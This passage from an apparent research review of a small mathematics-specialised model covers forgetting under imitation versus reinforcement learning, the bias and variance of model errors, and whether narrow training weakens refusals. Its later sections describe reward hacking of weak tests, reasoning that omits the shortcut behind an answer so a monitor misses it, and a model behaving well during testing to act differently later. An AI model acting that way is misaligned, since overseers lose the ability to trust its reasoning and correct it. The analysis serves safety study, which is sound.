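| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved greatly in mathematics. The copy trained by imitation lost 27 points on IFEval, while the other kept its IFEval score and improved on every other test. Since both trained on the same problems, the narrowness of the mathematics training can't explain the difference.

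Some of the loss may come from how the answers were formatted. HaluEval questions normally take a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the copy trained by imitation hardly ever gave an answer the scoring program could parse. It may still be able to spot an invented fact. A formatting problem would still fail a user who needs a plain answer, but it should be easier to fix than a lost ability.

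Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models, where the training method predicted transfer more consistently than size or model family. Their Transferability Index divides a model's average relative change on other tests by its average relative change in mathematics. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, so the raw scores are a better guide. A third copy of the 14-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate answers written without long reasoning, averaged 29.0% on the four tests at the bottom of the table, against 21.1% for the copy trained to imitate long reasoning. Yet the third copy's index is far worse, −250% against −41%, because it gained so little in mathematics.

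### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation based on how far training moves a model's output probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls. For each task they tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared models with similar accuracy on the new task. Performance on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed under reinforcement learning, but under supervised fine-tuning it fell as accuracy on the new task rose, most sharply for mathematics.

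Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.6 goes to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can make the model always right by removing the wrong answers and scaling up the right ones in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence of the trained model π from the starting model π₀ is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1}\approx 0.92\ \text{nats}$$

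A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If a teacher's examples contain only answer B, a model that imitates them perfectly gives B a probability of 1. Its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Both models are always right, but the imitating model has diverged much more from the starting model.

A model that is always right must have a divergence of at least 0.92 nats here, because the right answers began with a total probability of 0.4 and −ln 0.4 is 0.92. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-right model with this minimum divergence. Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and training often favours the right answer that was already more common, which is one source of the entropy loss described earlier. But even a model that always chose A would have a divergence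 of only 1.20 nats.

The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite direction, that of the starting model from the trained one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over prompts from the new task. In the example this is infinite for both trained models, because each gives zero probability to answers that the starting model often produced. If each model instead gave a total probability of 1% to the answers it had dropped, split in their original proportions, the divergences would be 2.09 nats after reweighting and 3.82 after imitating B. The imitating model is further from the starting model in either direction.

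Most of the evidence for this measure comes from a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on pictures of digits and clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the divergence in the other direction. In the language models, a curve fitted to the divergence explained 71%. The size of the change in the parameters explained only 34% to 58% in the classifier, depending on how they measured it.

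The classifier also showed that imitation need not be harmful. It forgot a lot when trained to label every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", but when Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels as close as possible to its starting predictions, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. On this account, forgetting depends on how unlikely the example answers are for the model learning them. Solutions from a much larger model, written in that model's style, are likely to be far from what the small model would produce.

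Reinforcement learning seems to retain old abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning because it trains on answers that the current model wrote. Its use of wrong answers, which fine-tuning normally leaves out, does not seem to explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct attempts retained old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while a method that learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

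Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task should disturb old knowledge. Not every kind of shift tracks forgetting, either. The internal representations of Huan and colleagues' two main copies moved by almost the same amount on the four tests at the bottom of the earlier table (36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation), but their average scores on those tests differed by 32 points.

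### Training on a model's own answers

If distant example answers cause the forgetting, developers could have the model write its own. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on safety.

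Fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which the divergence account doesn't easily explain. Keeping only a model's correct answers produces exactly the proportional reweighting of the A and B example, so it should have changed the model least. The extra forgetting is probably because the model makes repeated passes over one fixed sample and learns those particular answers too well. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, forgetting fell substantially. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

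They also ruled out the KL penalty in GRPO as the reason old abilities survive, since removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under fine-tuning, but the model then learned less of the new task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two.

A model can't teach itself to solve problems it never solves, so a weak base model still needs a teacher for hard mathematics. Developers can make the teacher's answers less damaging by choosing them more carefully. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, filters the fine-tuning data to try to make fine-tuning generalise as well as reinforcement learning.

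On this account, Weibo's self-distillation step should cause fairly little forgetting, because the solutions came from checkpoints of the same model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning run forgot no more than one trained by reinforcement learning. But Weibo favoured solutions to which the student assigned fairly low probability, which probably moved the student further from its starting point. The step also covered only mathematics, code and science, so it did not train the student in conversation.

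Checkpoint merging addresses conflict between the subjects within fine-tuning, which is a different problem. Weibo fine-tuned all the checkpoints it merged on the same kind of teacher-written material, so merging would be unlikely to restore an ability that all of them had lost. Weibo published no ablations, so the effect of merging on off-task performance is unknown.

### Rewards for a few kinds of task

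Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout and varied the prompts and the reward separately. Their mathematics training also improved programming, as described earlier. Conversation behaved differently. The table gives the share of comparisons that Qwen3-4B-Base won on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 5,000 prompts, in percent:

| Training prompts | Check of the final answer | Learned reward model |
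|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, mostly scientific | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended chat | – | 61.2 |

The untrained model won 4.3%, so even training on mathematics with an automatic check greatly improved its conversation. The gain then levelled off. By the fifth of 15 passes through the prompts, the runs' scores had begun to diverge on AlpacaEval 2 but stayed close in mathematics and programming. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many web questions with checked answers, won 30.3%.

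A plausible reason is that any of these rewards teaches a base model to give a complete answer and then stop, which is most of what it lacks at first. After that, checking the final answer does not reward clearer or more relevant replies. The learned reward model does, but only on prompts where replies can differ in those ways. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added less than 5 points on mathematics prompts and almost 13 on web questions.

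The size of these gains depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the scores above. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge, the mathematics run won only 8.9% and the chat run 21.9%. The chat run still scored higher, so the advantage of training on chat is fairly secure, but the scores vary too much between judges to show that mathematics training produces a good conversationalist.

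Imitation again did much worse than reinforcement learning on a similar budget. Fine-tuning the same base model on 5,000 example conversations reduced its AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 2.6%. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 mathematics solutions reduced its GPQA-Diamond score from 43.4% to 10.1%, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left that score unchanged. A score of 10.1% is well below chance, so the fine-tuned model must often have failed to give a readable choice.

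Transfer between mathematics and programming can also be lopsided. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and another on code to pick a correct solution from a list of candidates. On LiveCodeBench, training on code raised the accuracy of the selected solutions from 34.7% to 36.8%, and training on mathematics raised it to 36.5%. On the 2025 AIME, training on mathematics raised accuracy from 38.3% to 54.2%, but training on code raised it only to 44.6%. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that program tests are a noisier reward than checks of a mathematical answer, which would explain why training on code gave only a small gain even on code problems.

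Narrow training transfers less well in models that work with images. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) divided visual tasks into six categories, including charts, science diagrams and counting objects, and found that training on one did not reliably improve the others. Science problems made the models go back over their reasoning more often, while locating objects made them search the image more directly. Training probably transfers more easily between mathematics and programming because both benefit from long, careful deduction. If so, the good transfer between them is little evidence of how well training transfers to tasks that need a different approach.

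### Mixed prompts and the order of training

Adding other tasks is the natural remedy for narrow rewards. Yin and colleagues tried mixing mathematics and chat in one run, and training on them one after the other. Arena-Hard, in this table, is another conversation test, which uses difficult requests. All scores are percentages:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
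| Mathematics only, answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half and half, each with its own reward | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half and half, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat recovered most of the missing conversational ability, with little or no loss of mathematical ability. The two-stage runs used twice as many prompts, so their slightly higher scores may come from the extra training.

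The last row shows the clearest sign of forgetting under reinforcement learning. The model won 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after chat training, but only 52.2% after a further stage of training on mathematics. Training on mathematics alone could hardly have shown such a loss, because the base model had so little conversational ability to lose. The evidence is mixed, however, because the Arena-Hard score didn't fall. When the second stage used web questions instead of mathematics, the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed at 60.4%, which suggests that broader prompts protect existing abilities even when the reward still depends on checking the final answer.

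This makes Weibo's decision to train on general requests last sensible. The amount of such training may matter as much as its timing. In Yin and colleagues' chat runs, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. The runs with more prompts also took more training steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Weibo doesn't report how many open-ended prompts it used.

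Sarch and colleagues found that training with images also needed some open-ended tasks to preserve the model's ability to chat about pictures. Weighting all six task categories equally raised the average score by 5.8 points, compared with 4.8 to 5.2 for three other weighting methods. When they dropped the category on general knowledge and recognising objects, the average gain fell to 4.9 points, with most of the loss on charts and documents. The model still improved as much as before on the dropped category, so training on a category can help other tasks more than it helps the category itself.

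### The same training at several sizes

A small model might forget more because it has less room to store a new skill alongside the old ones, and earlier researchers had reported that larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating their fine-tuning on the chemistry questions with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models began with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of those abilities in reaching high accuracy in chemistry. The trade-off between new and old abilities was similar at all three sizes.

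Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning both in their models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and in those of 7 and 8 billion, but this doesn't establish that the smaller and larger models forgot the same amount.

Size also mattered less than the reward in Yin and colleagues' experiments. They repeated four of their runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, which is twice the size of their 4-billion-parameter model. After mathematics training, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.6%, about 6 percentage points above the smaller model's. Training it on chat with the reward model instead gave a win rate of 63.6%, 28 points higher.

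A small model can do badly at a task because it lacks training rather than because it is small. Before reinforcement learning on the task, Toshniwal and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model picked correct solutions to the 2024 AIME 48.8% of the time, barely above the 45.4% expected from random choice. Training raised its score to 65.0%. Without this training, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 61.3% and 65.8% on the same candidates. On programming, the small model improved much less and stayed behind the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, so training doesn't always make up for small size.

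Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Study into Small Reasoning Language Models*, describe forgetting as a particular problem for smaller models. But they trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on school mathematics and tested them only on mathematics and quantitative science, so their results can't show how much ability such models lose in other subjects.

All of these experiments were short compared with Weibo's training, which included seven passes over the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. A small network might run out of capacity only after training on that scale. Size also limits how much knowledge a model holds before specialisation, so a small model can score poorly on other tasks without any forgetting.

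### An experiment that separates the causes

To separate the effects of rewards, imitation and small size, researchers would have to vary the training method, the range of tasks and the model size within one experiment. They could start from the Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which can already converse, so the experiment could detect any loss of that ability. They would train separate copies of each model by imitation of a teacher, by reinforcement learning, and by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which is the usual recipe. They would run each method once with mathematics alone and once with equal parts mathematics and conversation. That makes 18 combinations, or 54 runs with three random seeds each.

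The researchers should compare models once they reach the same mathematics score, because forgetting under fine-tuning grows as a model learns more of the new task. They should test conversation, instruction following and factual knowledge before and after training, and record separately the answers that fail only because of their format. A few extra training runs from base models would show how much of a low score comes from abilities the model never had.

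Suppose that at one size the conversation score fell by these numbers of points:

| Method | Mathematics only | Mathematics and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 |

Changing both conditions would prevent the entire 20-point loss, but the share due to each depends on which changes first. Switching to reinforcement learning prevents 16 points of the loss if it comes first and 8 if it comes second. Adding conversation prevents 12 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders attributes 12 points to imitation and 8 to the narrow range of tasks.

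The same table at the other two sizes would show whether small models are more vulnerable. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 20 points and one with 32 billion lost 5, small size would be worsening the damage. If both lost 20, the small model might still be worse at conversation after training, but only because it was already worse before.

Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27 processor-hours each, so 54 similar runs would take about 1,100 to 1,500 processor-hours, and more for the largest models. Those runs limited answers to 3,072 tokens, whereas Weibo allowed 64,000. Repeating the experiment with answers that long would take far more processor time, but it would be worth doing for at least the smallest size, because a shortage of capacity would be most likely to appear during long training on long answers.

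## Loss of coherence and self-consistency as a safety problem

The harm a specialised model can do depends partly on whether it fails in the same way each time. Suppose a program reads invoices from an American supplier and always takes 03/04 to mean 3 April instead of 4 March. The error affects every such invoice and every copy of the program, but a few test invoices will expose it and one correction will fix it. If the program only occasionally misreads the date, testing may miss the error, though a second attempt will often correct it.

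A coherent model pursues the same aim and treats equivalent inputs alike across attempts, turns and wordings. Coherence doesn't guarantee safety, because a coherent model can make the same mistake every time, like a program that always misreads the date.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is steady and how much is scattered. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and, for multiple-choice questions, ask it how probable each option is. If *f* is the set of probabilities from one attempt and *y* is the right answer, the average error splits into two parts:

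$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(y)\big]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{-\ln \bar f(y)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of the attempts, rescaled so its probabilities sum to 1. Bias is the error of this average answer, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from it. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

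On a question with two options, a model that always gives the right option a probability of 0.4 has an error of −ln 0.4, or 0.92, all of it bias. A second model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 on half its attempts and 0.2 on the rest. Its average error is also 0.92, but its average probability for the right option is 0.5, so bias contributes 0.69 and variance 0.22. Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.24.

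For programming tasks, the measure uses squared error on each test, which makes it easier to interpret. If an attempt passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is *p*. Over many tests, it is the chance that a fresh attempt passes a test that an earlier attempt failed. Raising *p* from 10% to 90% cuts the error from 0.9 to 0.1 but raises error-incoherence from 0.1 to 0.9. A high value means that a model's failures seldom repeat, and such a model may fail very rarely.

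### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science questions, fixing real software and answering questions about AI safety. On questions where the models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of the error.

Models write more on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues controlled for this by splitting the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one, whichever model writes it. The correlation is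 solid, but its cause is not settled.

Size had a less regular effect. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the scattered share of the error stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

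Small size therefore doesn't by itself make a model's errors scattered. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of every size had almost the same error-incoherence at a given length of reasoning. Reasoning length predicts error-incoherence better than model size does, which matters for VibeThinker-3B because it writes long answers. But none of the models tested was as narrowly specialised as VibeThinker-3B, so it may not follow the same pattern.

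### What self-checking removes from VibeThinker-3B's errors

Averaging several attempts reduces scattered error and leaves steady error alone. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias did not change. Weibo's self-checking method, CLR, also combines many attempts, so the share of errors it removes gives a rough idea of how many were scattered. Xu and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

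| Test | One attempt | With CLR | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BruMO25 (Brown University Math Olympiad) | 93.8 | 99.2 | 87 |
| AIME25 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 62 |
| HMMT25 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 57 |
| AIME26 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 49 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 18 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 9 |

CLR removes about half the errors on AIME26 but only about a tenth on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that the model's mistakes vary more between attempts in competition mathematics than in science. This would be consistent with a lack of scientific knowledge, which further attempts can't supply.

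That explanation doesn't fully account for IMO-AnswerBench, a mathematics test on which CLR removes only 18% of the errors. Difficulty may matter as much as subject, because most attempts at a hard enough problem fail, whatever knowledge it requires.

The answer format also affects the comparison. Suppose a model is right on 40% of its attempts at an AIME problem and spreads its wrong answers over dozens of integers. The right answer is the most common, so a vote selects it. On a four-option science question, the model might choose the right option 30% of the time, one wrong option 40% of the time and the other two 15% each, so a vote over many attempts will usually select the wrong option. Equally scattered errors can therefore look more consistent on GPQA-Diamond than on the AIME. The AIME26 gain is also less than one problem out of 30.

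Anyone could measure the split between bias and variance on each question by sampling the public model repeatedly. Weibo presumably has the data already, because its published scores average many attempts per problem.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A model can also be inconsistent within one response, when its reasoning points to one answer and it gives another. Training that rewards only the answer does little to prevent this. If the model would have answered correctly whatever reasoning it wrote first, sound reasoning and nonsense earn the same reward, and other features of the training shape the reasoning.

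Cisco's Foundation AI team saw an extreme case while training an 8-billion-parameter model for computer security. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the model gave correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning. In one example, its entire reasoning on every prompt was the word "No". They attribute this to a reward that ignored the reasoning, combined with GRPO's bias toward short answers. The objective averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a correct 10-token answer gets 50 times the weight of each token in a correct 500-token answer.

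On tasks where the model was weak, it instead produced long stretches of gibberish and repeated words. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch made this worse because long answers then counted for more than short ones. Averaging within each answer before averaging across answers kept training stable. To address the empty reasoning, Yang and colleagues penalised responses whose reasoning was missing, very short or repetitive. They don't report how often either failure occurred.

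Lucky guesses also cause trouble, because a guess that happens to be the only right answer in its group gets an especially large advantage. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) identifies such lopsided groups as where GRPO is most vulnerable. It cites earlier measurements in which 3.5% to 51.8% of reasoning was faulty despite a correct final answer, depending on the model and the test.

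### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, devised two measures of how useful the reasoning text is. The first, causal importance, tests whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token *k* of *T*, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave:

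$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, between the yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.25 for the first half of its reasoning and 0.95 for the second, CIR is about 0.15, using natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.95 from start to finish, CIR is zero, because the model's answer was settled before the reasoning began.

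The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning. A program deletes the final answer from the text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then tries to work out the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. The reasoning is sufficient if the two answers match.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by RLVR on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. The causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, the written reasoning contributed little, since a copy of the model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Where either measure ended high, training with reasoning beat immediate answers by 18 percentage points.

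Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning largely prevented the problem. On eight tasks where both measures had fallen to nearly zero without this step, fine-tuning on 64 explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini brought causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 65% by the end of reinforcement learning. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, without reducing accuracy.

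These results are mildly reassuring about VibeThinker-3B, whose base model is closely related to Qwen2.5-3B. Weibo trained it on many complete solutions before any reinforcement learning, and it could hardly solve olympiad problems without writing out intermediate results. However, its Long2Short stage gave higher rewards to shorter correct solutions, which could encourage the model to omit steps that a reader needs. Weibo has not published either measure.

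Evidence from models that handle images is similar but weaker. In Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, GRPO reduced the share of responses whose answer matched their reasoning from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. Another language model judged whether they matched. Human experts who checked 50 of the problems also found a fall, but of only three responses. However, when Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and gave the model its own earlier reasoning, it kept its answer more often after GRPO than before, though still less than half the time on all three tests.

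Rewarding individual steps does not reliably make a model's reasoning more coherent. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics with rewards for steps that matched a reference solution. It solved 63.7% of the problems, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only the answer. Yet its reasoning was valid on 22% of 45 sampled questions, compared with 40% under the answer-only reward. The paper's results table does not support the abstract's claim of the reverse. A reward weighted nine to one in favour of steps produced valid reasoning on 60%. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a model can collect step rewards by writing many steps, some of which contradict one another.

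### Monitors that read the reasoning

Developers can use a monitor, often another language model, to read a model's reasoning and look for warning signs such as a plan to pass the tests without solving the task. This works only if the reasoning influences what the model does and the monitor can follow it. The reasoning is of little use to the monitor if it describes a legitimate calculation when the answer came from a shortcut, or if it influences the answer but omits the crucial step.

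Huang and colleagues report that on MMVU, a set of questions about videos, 18.4% of the responses of Video-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, combined sound reasoning with a wrong answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have approved all of them. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which a model identified enough evidence in its reasoning to answer a question, then refused on the grounds that there was none.

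Making the reasoning look better can make a monitor less useful. An empty trace at least makes it obvious that there is nothing to read. A penalty for short or repetitive text, like the one Yang and colleagues used, could replace the empty trace with plausible prose that has just as little influence on the answer. Yu and colleagues' rewards are better here because they measure whether the answer depends on the text. The researchers guarded against one form of cheating, in which the model copies the question into its reasoning, and the gains survived when they removed such copies. But reasoning can lead clearly to an answer and still leave out something else that influenced it, which may be what the monitor is meant to detect.

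A monitor should therefore watch what a model does as well as what it writes. Before relying on the written reasoning, developers could measure how much it affects the model's answers on the tasks the model will perform. The reasoning probably matters most on hard problems and least on easy ones that the model can answer immediately.

### Specialised models as parts of larger systems

Xu and colleagues present small reasoning models as a complement to large general ones. A general model might turn a user's request into a precise mathematical problem, pass it to VibeThinker-3B and use the answer in its next step. If the general model leaves out a condition, VibeThinker-3B will correctly solve the wrong problem, and checking its answer against that problem won't reveal the error.

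Errors also compound from one step to the next. If a job has twenty steps and each succeeds independently at VibeThinker-3B's LeetCode rate of 96.1%, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.961^{20}\approx 0.45$$

To finish 90% of such jobs, a model would have to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. The completion rate falls much faster when the steps are harder. If a model succeeded at each step 38.6% of the time, which is VibeThinker-3B's score on OJBench, it would finish only about 6% of three-step jobs.

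Failures are rarely independent in practice, and most of VibeThinker-3B's failures on LeetCode probably came from a single problem. If failures clustered completely, so that the model could do either every step of a job or none, 96% of the twenty-step jobs would succeed. The actual figure for any system depends on its mix of tasks and can't be worked out from a contest score.

An early mistake can also spoil later steps that would otherwise have gone well, much as models in long conversations build on their own premature answers. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. In their search experiment, where each model worked from its own previous steps, error-incoherence rose during the run, and the smaller models eventually lost the path and stalled.

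### Routing, outside checks and refusal

A router is a program that decides which model handles each request. It could send contest-style problems to VibeThinker-3B and everything else, including conversation and questions about obscure facts, to a general model. But a router that sorts by subject will also send VibeThinker-3B flawed problems, such as those that lack a necessary figure. To catch them, the router would have to check whether each problem is complete, which may be nearly as hard as solving it.

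Outside checks are more promising because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A program can substitute a solution back into an equation or run code against tests. Suppose each of the twenty steps has a check that catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, and the system tries once more after a detected error. If the error is steady, assume that the second attempt repeats it and the check gives the same verdict. The outcomes would be:

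| Kind of error | Job succeeds | Job stops at a detected error | Job finishes with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Steady | 45% | 51% | 4% |

The check doubles the success rate when errors are scattered. When they are steady, retrying is useless, but the check still stops most of the bad jobs, and the system can hand them to a person or a different model. The second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable. Retrying also works only if the step can be undone. A system can discard a wrong program but can't take back a payment or an email, so the check must come before the action.

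The last safeguard is to decline unfamiliar inputs. Training for reasoning tends to make models worse at declining, so the surrounding software should probably make this decision. It could, for instance, sample eight answers and reply only if at least six agree. This protects against errors that vary between samples, but offers almost no protection against an error the model repeats. If the model is right half the time and its wrong answers all differ, the system replies only about 14% of the time, and those replies are correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the system returns that answer 99% of the time.

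Software could instead measure how closely an input resembles the training problems. This would catch a request for legal advice but miss a familiar problem with one changed condition, and it might reject a new contest problem that the model could solve. Of the safeguards discussed here, an independent check before any irreversible action deserves the most trust, because it can catch both steady and scattered errors. The studies described here did not test how well any of these safeguards works with a small specialised model.

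### Whether scattered failure is the lesser danger

Some researchers see scattered failure as comparatively good news. A familiar worry about advanced AI is that a system will pursue a wrong aim competently and persistently. Hägele and colleagues argue that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. For example, an AI might intend to run a nuclear power plant but get distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This view comes from an earlier essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of those colleagues. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* summarises the essay's argument that what an entity can achieve towards a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, so an incoherent model will achieve less of anything, including harm.

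RobertM argues in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that a high share of variance in a model's error needn't be reassuring. If a powerful model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is a thousandth of that, nearly all its error comes from variance, but we could infer little from this about what it would do in pursuit of a goal of its own. One of the researchers replied that this is still "a much better position to be in", because bad behaviour would be unlikely to stay consistent from one copy or one moment to the next. The researchers also conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure, which covers only how consistent a model's errors are across attempts.

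RobertM's objection is strongest for a model that behaves well during testing in order to act differently later, because no measurement during testing would reveal this. The researchers' view is more persuasive for VibeThinker-3B. Weibo trained this small model to solve self-contained problems and never trained it to use tools, so it is poorly equipped to carry out any long plan.

Accidents can still be serious if a small model has wide permissions, and small models are cheap enough to run in very large numbers. A failure that happens once in 1,000 uses has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 300 tests, but it will happen about 100 times a day if the model is used 100,000 times.

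Specialised training can also teach a model to pursue a wrong goal consistently, though a modest one. Hägele and colleagues distinguish bias from failing to meet the training objective from bias caused by a badly chosen objective, and they expect the second to dominate as models improve if the objective is poor. Reward hacking is one example. A programming model that has learned to exploit weak tests may do so whenever it can, in which case more attempts or a majority vote would not correct the error.

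## Whether narrow training weakens safe behaviour outside the task

Specialised training may also change behaviour that its problems don't involve, such as refusing to help with a crime. Developers usually teach refusal in a separate stage, using harmful requests paired with example refusals. Training on mathematics includes no harmful requests and never rewards a refusal, so it does nothing to reinforce that behaviour.

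Narrow training can only weaken a model's habit of refusing harmful requests if the model had that habit to begin with. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to behave as an assistant, and it gives harmful answers to about 15% of the harmful requests in one large test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without that training, gives harmful answers to about 60%. VibeThinker-3B also began as a base model, so if it often fails to refuse, it might never have learned to.

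### Refusals after imitation and after RLVR

Those two rates come from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, who compared models before and after reasoning training on 1,418 harmful prompts. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table combines their five sets of prompts, weighted by size:

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Harmful before, % | Harmful after, % |
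|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
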